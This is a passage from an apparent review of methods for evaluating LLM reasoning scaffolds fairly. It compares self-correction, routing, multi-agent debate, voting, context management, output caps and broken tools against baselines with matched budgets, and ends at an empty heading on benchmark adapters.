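Reasoning models review their work before they answer, so these results might not apply to them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, located every candidate answer in the reasoning of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections after a first answer confirmed the existing answer. The text after the first answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025)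 reports that checks after answering corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all by changing their format.

In some tests, having the scaffold ask a model to revise its answer has a similarly small effect. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions. For four of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, revision was statistically no better than generating a fresh answer. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly worse when revising. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same general pattern.

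Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct option. Compared with ordinary self-revision, this feedback raised accuracy by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from the models keeping their correct answers, which they now did at least 97% of the time. When told they were wrong, the models found the right answer in 17% to 41% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing among the other three options.

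Evidence also suggests that self-correction helps newer models. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that reasoning models, unlike other models, have little or no "blind spot" for their own errors. Adding the word "Wait" to DeepSeek-V3's output raised its score on that benchmark from 0.567 to 0.902, almost equal to DeepSeek-R1's. A scaffold that inserts such a word can therefore change the result without any search or planning.

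The clearest gains are on tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without labels or tools. One task, finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, is hard to solve but easy to verify. On this task, a second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose only from 11.0% to 13.5%, which was not statistically significant.

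Given these results, the blanket claim that models can't correct themselves is too strong. But the results don't show that a second pass is better than other uses of the same computation, because Stav and colleagues compared a single answer with a procedure of two or three calls and did not test repeated sampling. A fair test of reflection needs a baseline with the same number of calls, such as self-consistency.

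### Routing and escalation

A system can also score higher because a stronger model does some of the work. Routing chooses a model before any model has answered, while escalation calls a stronger model after a failure or a sign of uncertainty. If the baseline uses only the cheaper model, the method gets credit for the stronger model's ability.

Suppose a cheap model solves 50% of tasks and a strong one solves 80% (these numbers are invented). Sending a random 30% of tasks to the strong model would solve 59% on average (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80). If a new system also sends 30% of tasks to the strong model and scores 63%, it beats the cheap model by 13 points, but random selection would account for 9 of those points and only 4 come from choosing which tasks to send.

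Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, recommend this random baseline, along with the small model alone, the large model alone and an oracle router that always makes the right choice. The oracle's accuracy is the most that any router could reach. The oracle beats the large model only on questions that the small model gets right and the large model gets wrong. If a benchmark has few of these, a router may save money but can't be much more accurate than always using the large model.

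Their own signal was disagreement among ten answers from the small model. On GSM8K, it beat random escalation by up to nine points at the same cost. On a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, a rule that only counted the digits and operations in each question did almost exactly as well as the signal, without calling a model. On those problems, the signal therefore added nothing beyond how hard the question looked.

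The ten answers also cost money on every question, whether or not the system escalates. If it draws k answers from the small model, escalates a share r of questions and pays γ times as much for a large-model answer, routing is cheaper than always using the large model only when

k + rγ < γ, or γ > k / (1 − r)

With k = 10 and r = 0.3, switching between models saves money only if the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much as the small one. The large model used by Pishehvar and colleagues was about 12 times the size of their small one, so if cost is proportional to size, always calling the large model would have been cheaper.

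Combining models can also help because one may solve tasks that the other misses, but the benefit tends to be smaller than it would be if the models failed independently. In Iyengar's data, the mathematics problems that were hard for Llama-3-8B were mostly hard for Gemma-7B too, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. Mixing the two models added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 expected from independent failures. The same study found 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted agents had solved.

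Evaluations should therefore also test the strongest model in a system alone, with as many tries as the system allows. In the HumanEval experiment, GPT-4 with retries scored 92.0%, seven points above escalation. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) lists a fuller set of baselines for a system with a junior and a senior model, including each model alone, a router that chooses from the question and a cascade that escalates when the junior model's confidence is low. Comparing a new switching rule with these baselines shows whether the rule is useful, since all the switching systems can use the same two models.

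### Finding these mechanisms in the logs

An evaluator with complete logs can find most of these mechanisms without rerunning the system, but measuring their effect usually requires running at least one new baseline.

| Mechanism | What to look for in the logs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | Several complete attempts at one task, repeated prompts, resets of the working files | Plain method with the same number of tries and the same stopping rule |
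| Test feedback | Test results in the prompt before the final answer | Plain method with the same tests and error messages |
| Oracle feedback | Calls to the grader before submission, or loops that end as soon as an answer is correct | Both systems without the labels |
| Routing | Different model names on different tasks | Each model alone, and random routing with the same share of tasks per model |
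| Escalation | A change of model name after a failure or a low confidence score | Strongest model with the same tries, and the plain method with the same sequence of models |

To measure the effect of retries, the evaluator can grade the first attempt at every task and compare that score with the final one. If a system scores 50% on first attempts and 70% at the end, retries added 20 points. Some of that gain may come from reasoning about the failure, as Reflexion intends. Giving the plain method the same number of attempts shows how much of the gain is possible without such reasoning.

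Oracle feedback can be harder to spot, because the program may call the grader without recording the call. One warning sign is that the system never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Stav and colleagues found that models without labels made such changes on up to 13% of questions in their two hardest sets of reasoning and knowledge problems. The sign isn't conclusive, since Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such changes on the logical formulas, where it could check its answers. The source code is better evidence when available.

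Logs from a routing system can also be misleading. The strong model may have a lower pass rate than the cheap one simply because the router sends it the hardest tasks. A fair comparison requires running both models on all the tasks.

A paper that claims an improvement in reasoning should include a single baseline with the same checks, number of tries and set of models as the proposed method. The two may still use different amounts of compute, because one attempt by tree search can use many more model calls than one chain of thought.

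## Comparing reasoning decompositions at equal budgets

A debate among three copies of a model uses several times as much compute as one answer from the same model, so a fair test gives a simpler method the same budget. Researchers have seldom done this. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, finds that researchers settled on the usual debate design by convention, without systematic comparison, and calls for benchmarks that take cost into account.

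### Units for the budget

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, measured budgets in three units. The simplest is the number of model calls. Another is the total number of tokens, n_I + n_O, where n_I counts everything the model reads and n_O everything it writes. The last is money:

cost = α₁ × n_I + α₂ × n_O

where α₁ and α₂ are the prices of an input token and an output token. Running time is a fourth possibility.

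Which method performs best can depend on the unit used to measure the budget. Counting calls favours methods that make a few long calls, because a debater's reply to three other answers counts the same as a one-word verdict on a branch in tree search. Counting tokens gives input and output tokens equal weight, which penalises debate and any agent that resends its history at every step. Measuring the budget in money usually gives input tokens less weight than output tokens. Measuring running time favours methods that make their calls in parallel, however many calls they make.

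Whatever unit a budget is measured in, it has to cover all the agents combined. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in teams of agents building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising as more agents joined. A chart of tokens per agent would make the team of eight appear to use the fewest tokens.

### A worked example with three debaters

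Suppose three debaters each write an opening answer and then revise it twice, each time after reading the answers from the previous round. The debate uses nine calls, so the baseline should be self-consistency with at least nine independent samples, since a vote among three would match only the opening round.

Nine samples may still be too few, because the later rounds reread earlier answers. Let the question take 200 tokens and every answer 300 (invented numbers). An opening call uses 200 + 300 = 500 tokens. A later call reads the question and three answers before writing a new one, so it uses 200 + 900 + 300 = 1,400. The whole debate uses

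3 × 500 + 6 × 1,400 = 9,900 tokens

which would pay for 19 independent samples. If the debaters reread the entire conversation instead of just the last round, the total is 12,600 tokens, or 25 samples.

| Budget matched by | Debate | One sample | Samples in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Output tokens | 2,700 | 300 | 9 |
| Money | 6.2 cents | 0.51 cents | 12 |
| All tokens | 9,900 | 500 | 19 |
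| All tokens, with a shared prompt counted once | 9,500 | 300, plus 200 for the shared prompt | 31 |
| Time, with parallel calls | 3 calls in a row | 1 call | No fixed limit |

The money row uses $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the Claude Sonnet prices in Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. An evaluator who expects readers to disagree about the budget unit can run the vote with 31 samples and also report its accuracy at 9, 12 and 19 samples.

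Voting works only if a program can check whether two answers match. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the usual baseline for code is retrying until the tests pass, as in the HumanEval experiment.

### What a vote does with more samples

Wang, Jain and colleagues model each question as having a fixed probability p that a sample is correct. With two possible answers and an odd number of samples n, the majority is right with probability

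Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

When each sample is correct with probability p = 0.6, a majority vote is correct 73% of the time with nine samples and 81% with nineteen. For p = 0.4, the figures are 27% and 19%. More samples make the vote more likely to return the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct, so accuracy on a benchmark split equally between these two kinds of question would stay at 50% for any number of samples. Wang, Jain and colleagues found that on problems selected because most samples were wrong, accuracy fell as the number of samples rose.

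When wrong answers are scattered, p can be well below one half. An answer that the model gives 30% of the time will tend to win against seven others at 10% each. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a lower bound for this case. With K possible answers and a lead of Δ for the correct one over the runner-up, a vote among N > K/Δ² samples is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

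With four options and a lead of 0.2, the condition already requires more than 100 samples, so this bound does not apply to a vote among five.

### Accuracy at several budgets

The ranking of two methods can reverse as the budget grows, which a comparison at a single budget can't show. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team under the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The table gives mean accuracy over four models and two sets of questions that require several linked facts. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps for successive workers. In the ensemble, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

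| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Sequential team | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

A paper that included only one row could report that debate beats a single agent by 8 points (first row), loses to it by 3 (third row), or performs about the same (last row).

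Such curves needn't take much more compute than single scores. An evaluator can draw 40 samples per question once, then vote over random subsets to estimate accuracy at any smaller sample count. For a debate, recording the vote after every round gives several points from one run. When Wang, Jain and colleagues plotted a six-agent debate against self-consistency, the two curves coincided for the first six calls because both methods begin with six independent answers. After that, the debate gained noticeably less from each call.

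The budget axis should show how many tokens each system used, which may be far below the cap. On FRAMES, one of the two question sets, Qwen3-30B with a cap of 10,000 tokens used 1,307 as a single agent, 4,061 in a debate and 5,571 in the ensemble. The accuracies were 26.3%, 24.0% and 26.3%, respectively. Plotting accuracy against tokens used would therefore favor the single agent more than the table does.

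### Debate against voting

Wang, Jain and colleagues allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency drew 20 samples, debate used six debaters over three rounds, for 18 calls, and Reflexion made up to ten attempts with nine reflections between them. On four of five sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, self-consistency generally scored higher than debate and Reflexion, and on HotpotQA it matched them. The agreement across sets is better evidence than the gap on any one set, because each set had only 100 questions and a single score could easily be off by several points.

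The researchers also measured how varied the answers were in each round. Variety fell steadily in the debate because the debaters read one another's answers and could converge on a wrong one, a problem that independent samples don't have.

In an earlier comparison, *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) similarly found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency or other ways of combining several reasoning paths. But tuning improved some debate systems a lot, and adjusting how readily the agents agreed could make debate outperform every other method tested. Smit and colleagues concluded that debate may be harder to optimise rather than inherently worse.

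Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. They set each method to about six calls. None beat a single chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Here are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, where MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions and MATH has competition problems:

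| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 65.3 | 91.1 | 71.7 |
| One chain of thought | 80.7 | 93.6 | 72.9 |
| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 95.7 | 74.0 |
| Debate, in the form Du and colleagues proposed | 74.7 | 94.9 | 75.4 |

The MMLU column also has a confound, because the chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think step by step and the debate prompt did not. That instruction raised a single agent's score by 15 points, so the debate's 6-point deficit may come from its prompt. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that adding chain of thought improved the debates. Their comparison therefore shows that published debate methods, used as published, are a poor use of compute, but it is weaker evidence about debate as a way of reasoning.

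Choi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of debate. They had five agents answer a question and took a vote, then had the same kind of agents debate before voting. The table gives mean accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Method | Calls | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the first answers | 5 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 15 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
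| Vote after five rounds of debate | 30 | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting did better with a third of the calls or fewer. But for Qwen, nearly all of the 3-point gap between the vote and the two-round debate comes from one benchmark of simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without it, the averages are 73.2% and 73.4%. Debate seems to have made Qwen get some easy sums wrong and otherwise made little difference, while using three times as many calls.

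The comparison also explains why debate can look good in other studies. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that standard debate beats a direct answer and a single chain of thought on most of its datasets, while some other debate methods score below them. Debate also usually beat a single answer in the experiments of Choi and colleagues, but most of the gain came from the vote.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each debater keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds the answers it reads to the tally. Suppose a debater's tally gives the right answer 6 out of 10, and all five agents choose the right answer with probability 0.6. One round adds five answers, of which three are right on average, so the expected share becomes

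(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

In the model, the agents' accuracy stays the same on average from one round of debate to the next, although it may drift either way in any particular debate. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. The model's debaters count answers without judging the arguments for them, so the model leaves out how debate is supposed to help. Still, the agents' measured accuracy before the final vote stayed almost flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

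### One agent and several with the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela regard the sequential team as the closest match to a single agent because both work through the question in order, though the team passes written messages from one step to the next. On MuSiQue, the harder question set, with a cap of 1,000 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 40.7% alone and 32.0% as a sequential team. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of those 124, the team had written down the right answer at an earlier step but gave a wrong final answer.

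They also make an argument from information theory. The agents compute their messages M from the context C, so M can't contain more information about the correct answer Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An ideal reasoner who sees the full context would therefore do at least as well as one who sees only the messages. But real models are far from ideal reasoners, and messages can help them without adding information, just as working through a long multiplication helps in finding the product. The inequality explains how a team can lose details, but it doesn't prove that a single agent will do better.

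Tran and Kiela accepted this limit and tested it by corrupting the model's reasoning text before it wrote an answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, Qwen3-30B scored 24.3% alone and 21.7% as a sequential team. With 70% replaced, it scored 20.0% alone and 22.5% as a team. Teams may therefore be useful when a single line of reasoning is likely to go badly wrong, although replacing tokens at random only crudely imitates real reasoning errors.

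### Hidden reasoning tokens

Researchers who run an open model themselves can stop its reasoning after an exact number of tokens. Providers of commercial models may hide the full reasoning and treat a requested budget as only a guide. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 thinking tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the interface reported an average of 1,687. The visible reasoning text came to about 359 tokens, and neither number measures how much computation took place.

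This problem affects the first row of the thinking-budget table. On FRAMES with a 100-token cap, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 84 thinking tokens as a single agent and 317 in a debate. The debate scored 64.9% and the single agent 36.8%. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro shrinks debate's average lead at that cap from 8 points to about 4.

Splitting a task among agents can also get a model to think more. To test this, Tran and Kiela asked a single agent to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. At the largest budget, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MuSiQue from 33.8% to 36.9%, above the debate's 35.4%. The same instruction didn't consistently help the open models. A team of agents that beats a plainly prompted single agent on a commercial model should therefore also be compared with a single agent prompted to reason longer.

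Tran and Kiela matched requested budgets because that was the only setting they controlled. It is safer to record the requested tokens, reported tokens, cost and running time for every system. Matching systems by cost at least covers the hidden reasoning that the provider charges for. Repeating the main comparison on an open model gives one result with an exact token count. Another check is to remove the token cap. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team on MuSiQue.

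### Teams on tasks that need tools

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions that a model can answer from its own knowledge, but *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams on six benchmarks that require tools and many steps. The comparison covers nine models and four kinds of team. Independent agents don't communicate, centralised teams have an orchestrator, decentralised teams debate, and hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with discussion among the agents. The table gives the mean success rates of a single agent and of the best kind of team.

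| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1, centralised | +28.2 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4, decentralised | +3.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across documents) | 31.8 | 34.7, decentralised | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 35.0, independent | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 51.1, hybrid | −1.1 |
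| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6, hybrid | −22.2 |

The paper reports these changes in relative terms, so its headline figure of +80.8% corresponds to the 28-point gain on Finance Agent. An analyst's question splits into regulatory news, company filings and operations, which different agents can research at the same time. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, but the teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

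It isn't clear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say that they matched the maximum number of iterations and the total reasoning tokens, but they also report that teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent, and they describe this overhead as a larger token budget. The losses on PlanCraft are convincing either way, since extra computation would have favoured the teams. The finance gain is harder to interpret because even the independent agents, which never communicated, improved on the single agent by about 20 points. More searching may explain much of the gain, but the study has no majority-vote baseline to test that.

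Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold fits the results on PlanCraft and Finance Agent. But Terminal-Bench falls below it, and teams gained almost nothing there. The evidence for the statistical term behind the threshold is also only suggestive after correction for multiple tests. The two coding benchmarks had 20 tasks per configuration, with typical intervals of 20 points either way. The threshold is a reasonable hint about where to try a team first.

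### A procedure in the prompt or in an orchestrator

Decomposition can also come from software that leads a model through a fixed procedure. Dennis and colleagues tested this with LangGraph, a framework for laying out tasks as graphs of steps. In one version, LangGraph gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the instructions for the current step and made an extra model call at each branch to choose the next one. In the other, the same model had the entire procedure in its prompt and chose each step itself. Each version handled 200 simulated customer conversations for each of three procedures. A conversation counted as a failure if another run of Claude, acting as judge, scored it 3 or lower out of 5 for completing the procedure.

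| Procedure | Version | Failures | Calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps | Whole prompt | 11.5% | 8.7 | 27,687 | 10.3 cents |
| | LangGraph | 24.0% | 10.8 | 17,645 | 7.7 cents |
| Zoom support, 14 steps | Whole prompt | 0.5% | 6.9 | 21,429 | 7.6 cents |
| | LangGraph | 9.0% | 9.4 | 12,517 | 5.4 cents |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | Whole prompt | 5.0% | 10.0 | 68,132 | 22.3 cents |
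| | LangGraph | 17.0% | 17.3 | 42,876 | 17.4 cents |

Putting the procedure in the prompt took fewer calls but more tokens and money, because the model reread the procedure at every turn. The budgets were therefore unequal, and the 30% to 40% difference in cost might have paid for a useful addition to the LangGraph version, such as a second opinion at each branch.

The result doesn't depend much on the judge. Claude rated the whole-prompt version higher on all 15 combinations of procedure and quality criterion. When GPT-4.1 rescored the same conversations, it rated the whole-prompt version significantly higher on 11 combinations and the LangGraph version significantly higher on none. The whole-prompt version's large lead in naturalness under Claude almost vanished under GPT-4.1, which suggests that Claude's ratings were biased towards its own unconstrained style.

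The experiment holds the model and the procedure fixed but changes two things about the scaffold. In the LangGraph version, LangGraph chooses the branches and the model can't see the rest of the procedure. A third version, in which LangGraph chooses the branches but the model sees the whole procedure, would separate the effects of these two changes. If it did as well as the plain prompt, the LangGraph version's worse results would be due to the missing context rather than the orchestration.

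These conversations also differ greatly from software repair. The agents had no tools, the customers were simulated, and even the longest procedure took up only about 4,000 tokens. The simulation also introduced errors. In a travel conversation that Dennis and colleagues present as an example of LangGraph losing information, the customer first treats €2,600 as the total for four people and then insists it was the budget per person. Dennis and colleagues say that orchestration may still help with weaker models, tools that change outside systems, or steps that need different models. Their result applies best to a capable model following a known script that fits easily in its prompt.

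### Where decomposition can still win

Tree search has clearly beaten voting at an equal budget in one case, the Game of 24. Wang, Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy with self-consistency, a voting method, levelled off early, while tree of thoughts went on to beat it by a wide margin. With the weaker GPT-3.5, tree search did worse than voting. Rating partial solutions at random caused a steep drop in tree search's accuracy. With GPT-4 generating the steps and GPT-3.5 rating them, tree search solved 72 of 100 puzzles for $33.53, compared with 76 for $159.87 when GPT-4 did both.

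But voting is a weak baseline for this game, because a vote discards a correct expression that appears only once. Checked retries, which Potamitis and Arora found more cost-efficient than tree search, would keep it. So beating a vote isn't enough to show that the search is worth its cost.

Debate may do better when the agents differ. When Choi and colleagues gave five agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, for a set of medical questions, debate reached 84.2% and voting 82.4%. But with roles such as mathematician and lawyer on GSM8K, the best debate scored 89.0% and voting 93.7%.

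Mixing models in a debate did no better than one call to the stronger model in tests by Zhang, Cui and colleagues. When each debater used either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random, the standard debate averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks. They compared this with 72.5%, the mean of the two models' scores with a single chain of thought, but GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks with one chain of thought.

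Changing the rules of debate could improve its results. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that competing debaters mislead one another to win, and that debaters seeking consensus drop useful disagreements too soon. The paper's collaborative protocol beat earlier debate protocols at tasks such as detecting errors. The natural next step would be to compare it with voting at the same budget.

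Supporters of teams also point out that parallel work saves time. In an invented example, one agent that needs half a minute per document would take six minutes to read twelve. Four agents reading three each would take two and a half minutes, including a minute for planning and merging. For someone waiting for an answer, that can be worth a larger bill. This is a strong argument for teams over a single long run, but a much weaker one over self-consistency, because its samples can all run at once, while a debate must finish each round before starting the next. Kim and colleagues found that both delays and token use grew substantially with the number of agents.

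Another objection is that equal token counts penalise methods designed to use more computation. Someone who needs the highest possible accuracy may not care that a method is inefficient at 1,000 tokens if it keeps improving at 100,000. This is a good reason to extend both curves to the larger budget. If the baseline has levelled off and the new method is still improving, as in the Game of 24 with GPT-4, the new method's advantage over that baseline is genuine. However, the baseline must be able to use the larger budget. A single agent that stops after 1,300 tokens does no better with a cap of 10,000, but that budget is enough for seven such runs and a vote.

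## Context, tools, benchmark adapters and test machines

Two agents can have the same budget and still work under unequal conditions. One scaffold may delete old test results that the other keeps, or a benchmark may be unable to read a correct answer because of how the agent submitted it. Such differences have little to do with how an agent divides up a problem, but some change pass rates more than most reasoning methods do.

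### How scaffolds manage context

In a long repair, much of the conversation that the scaffold resends at every step is tool output, such as files, search results and test logs. As the context window fills up, the scaffold needs a way to make room. Four are common, and many scaffolds combine them:

- Truncation cuts text out. The scaffold may keep only the beginning and end of a long test log, or drop the oldest messages.
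- Stubs replace an old tool result with a short marker, such as a note that the agent read a certain file. The model can see that it did the work but has to repeat it to get the result back.
- Recall keeps the full results in storage and gives the model a way to fetch them. This takes extra steps, and the model has to realise that it needs something it can no longer see.
- Summarisation, often called compaction, has a model write a shorter account of the earlier conversation and continues from there. It costs a model call and can lose details that matter later.

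A scaffold can also end the attempt when the conversation outgrows the context window. For example, mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source agent that gives the model a shell, works this way, although it does trim long results from individual commands.

A scaffold's rules for managing context can favour one reasoning method over another. A method that writes a plan at the start needs the plan to stay in the prompt. A method that hands work to subagents keeps its main conversation short, so in a scaffold without context management it might score higher for that reason alone.

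Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a form of truncation on coding tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The control scaffold sent the whole conversation every time and stopped when the context window was full. The other version began shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the four newest results whole, cut older ones to their beginning and end, and halved the permitted length each time a result's age doubled. In one attempt, the model eventually saw only 512 characters of a 26,684-character result.

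| Benchmark | Context window, in tokens | Solved with the full conversation | Solved with shortened results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |

Shortening the context raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 17 percentage points in the smallest context window. Three other models also solved more of the same 169 tasks in that window, and Devstral improved the most, from 22 to 53. The advantage disappeared in the widest window, so the result applies to agents that are close to filling their context window.

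Besides the shortening, the new version warned the model when it repeated a failing command or kept reading without editing, and it corrected a few predictable command errors. These additions didn't raise the number of solved tasks in the wide window, so context probably accounts for most of the gain. The evidence from a third benchmark, FeatureBench, is less clear, because the new version solved no more tasks in the wide window but got more of the required tests to pass.

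Both versions had the same time limit, yet the one with shortened results read 80.7 million prompt tokens in the smallest window and the control only 37.8 million. A larger token budget would not have helped the control, because it had already stopped. The experiment therefore shows that shortening is better than stopping. Lewis didn't compare it with summaries or recall, and each version attempted each task only once. (Fan and colleagues vary context management by itself inside one scaffold.)

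In the logs, a sudden drop in prompt length shows where a scaffold compacted the conversation, and an overflow error shows where it didn't. An evaluator can then estimate how much the overflows lowered the score. Liu and Han (2026) did this in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a study of seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They mostly found that changing the scaffold affected results no more than a rerun did. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent overflowed on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code and OpenCode together solved only three of those 11, so solving those three would raise mini-SWE-agent's score on the 45 tasks by 6.7 points. On 445 easier tasks, the same calculation gives 1.3 points.

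The simplest remedy is to repeat the comparison with a context window too large for either scaffold to fill. If the gap closes, context management was the cause. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator can set both scaffolds to compact their context at the same length. Liu and Han did this for the two Qwen models, at about 78,000 tokens. With GLM-5.3-Flash, they left Claude Code at its default, and it typically didn't compact until 168,000 tokens, while OpenCode still compacted at 78,000.

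### Responses that reach the output cap

An output cap limits the length of a single response, including the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning hasn't requested a tool yet. Some scaffolds then prompt it to continue, and others end the attempt.

Liu and Han found a large difference of this kind on those 445 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Scaffold | Pass rate | Attempts with a response cut at the cap | Attempts that ended there |
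|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 78.2 | 52 | 1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 79.3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode | 70.1 | 38 | 34 |

OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points. It capped responses at 32,000 tokens and did not continue those that reached the cap. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed, and in 32 the agent hadn't changed any files.

By two estimates, the cap accounts for roughly half of OpenCode's deficit, or a little more. Claude Code solved 69% of the tasks on which it had at least one cut response. At that rate, OpenCode's 34 attempts would have produced about 23 passes instead of one, adding 5 points to its score. Liu and Han also recalculated the gaps without the tasks on which either scaffold reached an output, time or step limit. OpenCode's deficit fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent.

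Direct tests were less conclusive. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which OpenCode had ended at the cap in an earlier attempt and ran each one twice with the old cap and twice with a cap of 131,000 tokens. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). In another test, they gave OpenCode the message that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. The average pass rate on 41 tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, which was also not significant.

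The problem that the two tests were meant to fix did not occur often in either. The message to continue was needed in only 15% of the new attempts, although the cap had cut off a response on 33 of the 41 tasks the first time. Different tasks hit the cap in different runs, so rerunning only the tasks affected earlier is a weak test. Running the whole task set with both caps would be a better test.

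The time limit was another possible explanation, because OpenCode's was shorter than Claude Code's. No OpenCode attempt on the 445 tasks reached its limit. Some attempts on the 45 hardest tasks did, but with Claude Code's limit OpenCode passed 32 of 89 attempts instead of 31.

A low output cap could also distort a comparison of reasoning methods by favouring decomposition. A model that reasons at length in one response is more likely to reach the cap than a model that spreads the same reasoning over several calls. Evaluators should count the responses that the cap cut off, then raise the cap or have both systems continue those responses in the same way. Terminal-Bench reports that the errors remaining in version 4.0 are largely refusals by the model and responses that exceeded the output limit.

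Step caps need similar care because scaffolds count steps differently. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps in each scaffold, but the cap covered only the main conversation, so a scaffold that used subagents could make further model calls that did not count toward it.

### Tools that fail silently

Two scaffolds can list the same tools even when one has a tool that doesn't work on the test machine. For example, OpenCode downloads its file-search program on first use. Liu and Han ran their tests without internet access, so the download failed and two search tools didn't work. They installed the program in advance for their main results and kept the runs without it as a check.

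The broken tools made no consistent difference. On the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower without them, a difference of only five tasks. On the larger set, it scored about 2 points lower without them with that model and about 2 points higher with Qwen3.8-27B. The loss may have been small because the model could still search through the shell, so the same failure could be serious in a scaffold without one.

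The obvious sign of a broken tool in the logs is that it returns the same error in every attempt. Calling each tool once inside the test container before the evaluation begins would catch most such failures. If the evaluation is meant to measure a product as its users receive it, the results should also list the version with the broken tool separately.

### Adapters between agent and benchmark

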